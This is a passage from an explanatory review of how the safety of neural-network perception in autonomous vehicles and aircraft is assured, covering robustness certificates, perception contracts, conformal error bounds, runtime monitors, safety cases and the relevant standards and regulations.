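Sceptics of certification can make the sharper objection that ordinary tests can support the same statistical claim without a verifier. Suppose a developer photographs 300 randomly chosen stop signs, each in clear air and again in fog. Every foggy photograph lies inside the perturbation set around its clear partner, and a verifier certifies all 300 sets. By the 3/n rule, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of signs in such fog would fail either check. But if the developer had simply run the network on the 300 foggy photographs and it had got them all right, the limit would be the same.

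The proof removes the need to assume how often each fog density occurs on the road, though the 300 places are still a sample. The limit from the tests holds only for the mix of densities in the photographs, so it may fail on a road where thick fog is more common. The proof covers every density in its range at each of the 300 places, so it holds for any mix of those densities, provided the image model is also accurate at the densities nobody photographed.

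A guarantee that holds for any mix of conditions is more useful when the developer knows less about the actual mix. Fog varies so much between regions and seasons that such a guarantee would be valuable. It adds less for camera tilt, because a manufacturer can measure tilt across its own fleet and sample from the measurements. However, certificates are easier to obtain for camera tilt than for fog, because the image models for camera rotation are much better.

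Other researchers doubt that testing can ever be enough. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues argue in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) that validating the complete operational design domain is impossible because sensor data have so many dimensions. Schnitzer and colleagues argue that a statistically significant estimate of a system's behaviour would take an impractical number of samples.

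Both points are right about exhaustive coverage and very strict claims. They are weaker against a modest claim about a failure rate, because the number of tests needed to support such a claim does not grow with image size.

In practice, Schnitzer and colleagues' safety case for the train relies mainly on tests. They list the conditions the network must withstand, including sensor noise, dirt on the lens, bad light, weather and partly hidden track. For each condition, the network's score must exceed a threshold that reflects how likely and how serious it is. Because nobody can show that the list is complete, they also require a search for weaknesses outside it.

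### Perception contracts

None of this yet connects an image to a vehicle. A perception contract makes the connection by stating how wrong the network may be in each situation. For every true state x of the vehicle, such as its distance from a stop sign, the contract M(x) is the set of outputs that the network may produce there. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give two conditions:

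- **Conformance:** in every safe state x and every environment covered, the network's actual output lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** whichever output in M(x) the network produces, the controller keeps the vehicle in the safe states.

For the stop sign, M(x) could contain every reported distance within 2 metres of the true one. To establish correctness, engineers can then prove, without looking at any images, that a car that needs 25.55 metres to stop will stop in time if it starts braking when the reported distance falls to 27.55 metres. The difficulties of fog and glare affect only the conformance condition, which a certificate could establish for a defined set of images and tests could support statistically. The certificate would have to limit the error in the reported distance, since proving that the class stays "stop sign" is not enough.

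According to Miao and colleagues, earlier work on lane keeping proved correctness by analysing the program but checked conformance only against data. That is a reasonable compromise as long as the result is not presented as a proof that the car keeps its lane in fog.

### Setting the error bound from data

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can supply the number in such a contract. A developer collects N independent approaches to stop signs and records the largest error in the reported distance during each. The developer then sorts the N errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

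(N + 1)·(1 − α), rounded up,

where α is the acceptable probability of exceeding the bound. With N = 199 and α = 5%, this is position 200 × 0.95 = 190. Suppose that the 190th error is 2.4 metres. If the next approach comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 190 in 200 chance of being no larger than 2.4 metres. A car that starts braking at a reported 27.95 metres will stop in time on at least 95% of such approaches, on a dry road.

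The method works whatever the shape of the error distribution. It also counts whole approaches rather than frames, so the bound holds even though neighbouring frames tend to fail together. A missed sign has to count as an infinite error. In the example, the bound stays finite with up to nine approaches that include a miss, but a tenth would make it infinite.

There are two reasons to read the 95% cautiously. It is an average over all the sets of 199 approaches the developer might have collected, and for any one set the true figure will usually be between 92% and 98%. More importantly, failing on one approach in 20 would be intolerable in a car. Reducing that to one in 10,000 takes at least 9,999 approaches, and with that minimum the bound is the largest error among them.

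The bound, like the limit from passed tests, holds only for the mix of conditions in the data. If the error exceeds 2.4 metres on every foggy approach, and fog is present on 1% of the recorded approaches but 20% of those in another region, the error would exceed the bound there about 23% of the time instead of 5%.

In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) turn such bounds into claims about a vehicle's path. They divide the possible states into regions and calculate a bound for each, because perception errors are often larger in some places than others. The permitted probabilities of exceeding the regional bounds add up to the overall 5%. A program then calculates every state the vehicle could reach if the errors stay within the bounds. For the stop sign, this would allow the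 network larger errors at 60 metres, where no decision depends on its estimate, without widening the margin at 26 metres.

The method was tested with blurred images on Mountain Car, a standard toy problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. In the best result, 95.2% of 2,000 test runs stayed within the error bounds. The calculated range of positions was about a fifth narrower than with the best earlier method, which varies the bound over time. The calculation took 256 hours, compared with 48 hours for the earlier method.

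The other test used a tenth-scale racing car that turns a corner guided by 21 lidar rays. The errors stayed within the bounds in 97.5% of runs, and the program showed that the car would stay at least 21 cm from the walls in any such run. The earlier method gave about 20 cm, so the gain was small.

In both cases the calibration and test runs came from the same distribution and used the same controller. The results confirm that the method works when its assumption holds, but they are not evidence that it works when the weather changes. A developer who changes the controller would also need new data, because the car would then visit different places and record different images.

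### Checking the model in a new place

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) address that dependence. They divide the possible states into tiles and record what the perception system reports in each. They use these records to calculate an interval for the probability of each possible report. A program called a model checker then finds the lowest chance of success consistent with these intervals. Finally, the researchers collect data in the new environment and calculate, for each tile, how likely the new reporting probabilities are to lie within the old intervals.

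They tried this on a simple task in which an agent moves towards a target whose position it can only estimate, with artificial noise instead of images. In four runs of the check in an unchanged environment, this probability was between 0.65 and 0.78. It was 0 in all ten environments with a biased estimate, where the agent's success rate fell from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5%. The check therefore separated the two groups perfectly, but the comparison left out smaller shifts, which the researchers could not clearly label and which a developer would most need help with.

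The reported figure is also the median over all tiles, so nearly half of them could be worse. The median therefore cannot be used as a measure of confidence in the whole model. If each of the experiment's 576 tiles independently had a 0.78 probability of being valid, the chance that all of them were valid would be about 1 in 10^62. Peper and colleagues chose the median because the worst tile often has too little data to support a conclusion. The median can signal that the environment has changed, but it does not extend the original guarantee to the new environment.

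The guarantees were loose. Without any shift, the model checker could guarantee a success rate of only 58%, although the agent succeeded in every simulated run. For Mountain Car with noisy images, the guarantee was 99.9%, but it applied only to starting points close to the top of the hill, with the car already moving towards the top at or near full speed.

### Monitoring while the vehicle moves

The fourth step of the argument must handle whatever the other three missed. Ferreira and colleagues list what a monitor may face: ordinary errors on familiar data, objects of an unknown class, degraded images, familiar objects with an unfamiliar appearance (such as an overturned truck), and deliberate attacks. They argue that developers should judge a monitor by how many wrong outputs it catches, because an unusual image may be harmless and a familiar one may still cause an error. Much research instead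 focuses on detecting inputs that differ from the training data.

A monitor's false alarms also matter. Suppose that a network misses the sign on 100 of 10,000 approaches, and that a monitor catches 90% of the misses but also raises an alarm on 5% of the approaches where the network detects the sign. The monitor reduces the dangerous cases from 100 to 10, but it also raises 495 unnecessary alarms, more than five for every useful one. That may be acceptable if each alarm only slows the car slightly, but if each one makes the car brake hard, the monitor could cause crashes. An alarm must also come while the car still has room to stop, and the driver-assistance system in the NHTSA investigation did not meet this requirement.

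A less disruptive response is to correct the output instead of rejecting it. Miao and colleagues train a second network to estimate which true states could have produced the current output, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them, such as the shortest possible distance to the car in front. They tested this on 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios, in varied weather, where the original system had become unsafe. The correction kept 33 safe and lengthened the corrected drives by only 2.8% on average. They suggest that the other 12 failed because the learned contract did not fully match the real errors. The monitor therefore depends on the same conformance condition as the proof and may fail in the same weather.

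*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that restricts the vehicle's actions. A network returns a set of possible positions, chosen by conformal prediction to contain the true one with a stated probability. The shield permits an action only if it is safe enough for every position in the set. In a simulation of aircraft taxiing, with a small robot as the aircraft, the method generally made failures less likely. At a stated probability of 95%, the robot also completed its run more often than without the method. At higher probabilities the sets grew, and the robot often had no permitted action.

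A taxiing aircraft can stop when that happens, but an aircraft about to land cannot. The safety guarantee is also incomplete, because the calibration images came from positions chosen without the shield, and the shield changes where the vehicle goes. Scarbro and colleagues leave a method for correcting this to future work. Even with perfect perception, their bound on the chance of failure over n steps is 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, where λ is the risk the shield accepts when it permits an action. With λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, the bound is 96%, which is almost uninformative.

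### A safety case for the stop sign

A safety case puts these pieces in order and shows what is missing. For a car designed to drive on paved roads at up to 30 miles per hour, in daylight, with visibility of at least 200 metres, the top claim might be that it fails to stop at fewer than one in 10,000 stop signs. That number is an illustration, and a real one would have to come from an analysis of how often such a failure leads to a crash.

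| Sub-claim | Evidence | What remains assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the sign by a given distance leaves time to stop | Braking tests; a proof that the controller is correct under the perception contract | Friction, reaction time, working brakes |
| The network meets that distance across the operating conditions | Independent real approaches; a conformal bound on the distance error | Approaches are representative; labels are right |
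| No failures hide between the tested values of haze, brightness and camera angle | Certificates around photographs kept out of training | The image model; the verifier; the car's arithmetic |
| Brief losses of the sign do not release the brakes | Closed-loop tests on a track and in simulation | The simulator; other drivers' reactions |
| The car notices when it leaves its operating conditions, and slows down | Tests of the monitor, with misses and false alarms counted | Unknown conditions resemble the tested ones |
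| Attacks are either covered or unlikely enough to leave out | Tests with stickers and patches, or a written argument | Attackers' motives and access |

The second row requires the most testing. If perception may account for half of the permitted failures, the network has to miss fewer than one sign in 20,000, and showing this takes 60,000 independent approaches without a miss. A monitor that caught 90% of misses in time would reduce the number of approaches to 6,000. But the developer would then have to show that the monitor catches 90% of the rare misses in ordinary driving, not only of those provoked on a test track.

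Certificates appear in only one row, and the rest of the case would still hold without them. To replace them, the developer would have to argue that the tests were dense enough, or that the mix of conditions in the tests matched the mix on the road. That may be possible for brightness, but it would be difficult for combinations of haze, brightness and camera angle.

For the last row, Schnitzer and colleagues accept an argument in place of robustness tests. The developer must explain why the system does not need adversarial robustness, and a team with expertise in safety, AI and the field of use must approve the explanation. For the train, they argue that an attacker is very unlikely to craft adversarial inputs, and that even academics question the benefit of testing and hardening networks against them.

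The same argument would be harder to defend for a stop sign, because anybody can put a sticker on one. In their risk assessment, Pavlitska and colleagues rate crafted objects placed in the scene and stickers on vehicles as high risks, and consider them moderately feasible because the attacker has to get close. A developer could more reasonably leave out attacks that change every pixel slightly, since someone with that much access to the camera's data could do worse by simpler means. Certificates for small norm balls would then play little part in the safety case, and the developer could work on certificates for haze and camera angle instead.

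### What do standards and authorities ask for?

The main standards and rules for road vehicles require a reasoned safety argument and tests, but none requires a manufacturer to supply a robustness certificate. The table sorts them by how they treat each kind of evidence. ISO and UL standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, so "required" in the table applies to a company that claims to follow them.

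| Document | Formal proof | Scenario tests |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | allowed | required |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | allowed | robustness testing recommended |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | explains how to use it | outside its subject |
| ISO 34502 | outside its subject | provides a framework for them |
| UL 4600 | allowed as evidence | allowed as evidence; choice of methods must be justified |
| UN rules on automated driving | allowed in the safety case | required, in simulation, on tracks and on roads |
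| EASA guidance on machine learning | proposed as a way to meet objectives | testing expected, without a fixed set of scenarios |

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, such as a camera that cannot see through fog. Developers following it evaluate known hazardous scenarios and look for unknown ones. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that the standard does not explicitly mention deep neural networks. In their comparison, ISO/PAS 8800 gives the fullest guidance on machine learning in road vehicles, and recommends redundancy, robustness testing and more varied training data. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, lists adversarial weakness as a problem and requires a rigorous justification of every safety claim.

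ISO/IEC 24029-2 provides a methodology for using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, and ISO 34502 provides a framework for evaluating automated driving by scenarios. This division closely matches the one in the debate over certificates and tests. A developer who wants to combine the two kinds of evidence can follow both standards, but has to link them in the safety case.

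The most important recent change came on 24 June 2026, when the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules include a shared method for validating such vehicles (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Under the global technical regulation, a manufacturer must provide a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after sale, and validation in simulation, on tracks and on real roads (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). A companion regulation covers the approval of cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles.

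The draft regulation required automated driving systems to pose no unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. A manufacturer could therefore include certificates in its safety case, but would have to persuade an assessor that they are relevant. The rules also rely heavily on data from vehicles already in use, where the rarest failures are most likely to show up.

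Aviation authorities have shown more interest in formal proof. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) worked with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on ForMuLA, a project on using formal methods in learning assurance, which is EASA's approach to giving confidence in a trained model. Slides by Cofer (2023) describe the outcome as a proposal to accept formal methods as a means of compliance for several key certification objectives. A later EASA document calls them an efficient means of meeting such objectives, which loosely recommends them but does not require them. The project's industrial example was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of equipment. It did not interpret camera images, so applying formal methods to a task like detecting a runway in haze would still be a large step.

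EASA's guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them in teams, with people overseeing the decisions. EASA acknowledges that several areas need more research before compliance can be efficient and practicable. Its follow-up project on approving machine learning studied whether data are representative and whether models generalise and are robust, according to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*. The agency has since begun to turn the guidance into rules. It proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to the separate fields of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). The first proposal covers the same two levels, assistance and teamwork, so it would be better suited to a network that advises a pilot whether the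 runway is visible than to one that lands the aircraft alone.

Paul, Prince and colleagues developed an assurance approach for the US Federal Aviation Administration using an AI system that helps align an aircraft with the runway. It builds on the "overarching properties", three conditions that any aircraft system should meet. The specified behaviour must be what is wanted, the system must implement it correctly under foreseeable conditions, and anything else in the system must do no unacceptable harm. A certificate can help with the second condition once somebody has specified the behaviour, but it can't help with the first, where a perception network's specification is weakest.
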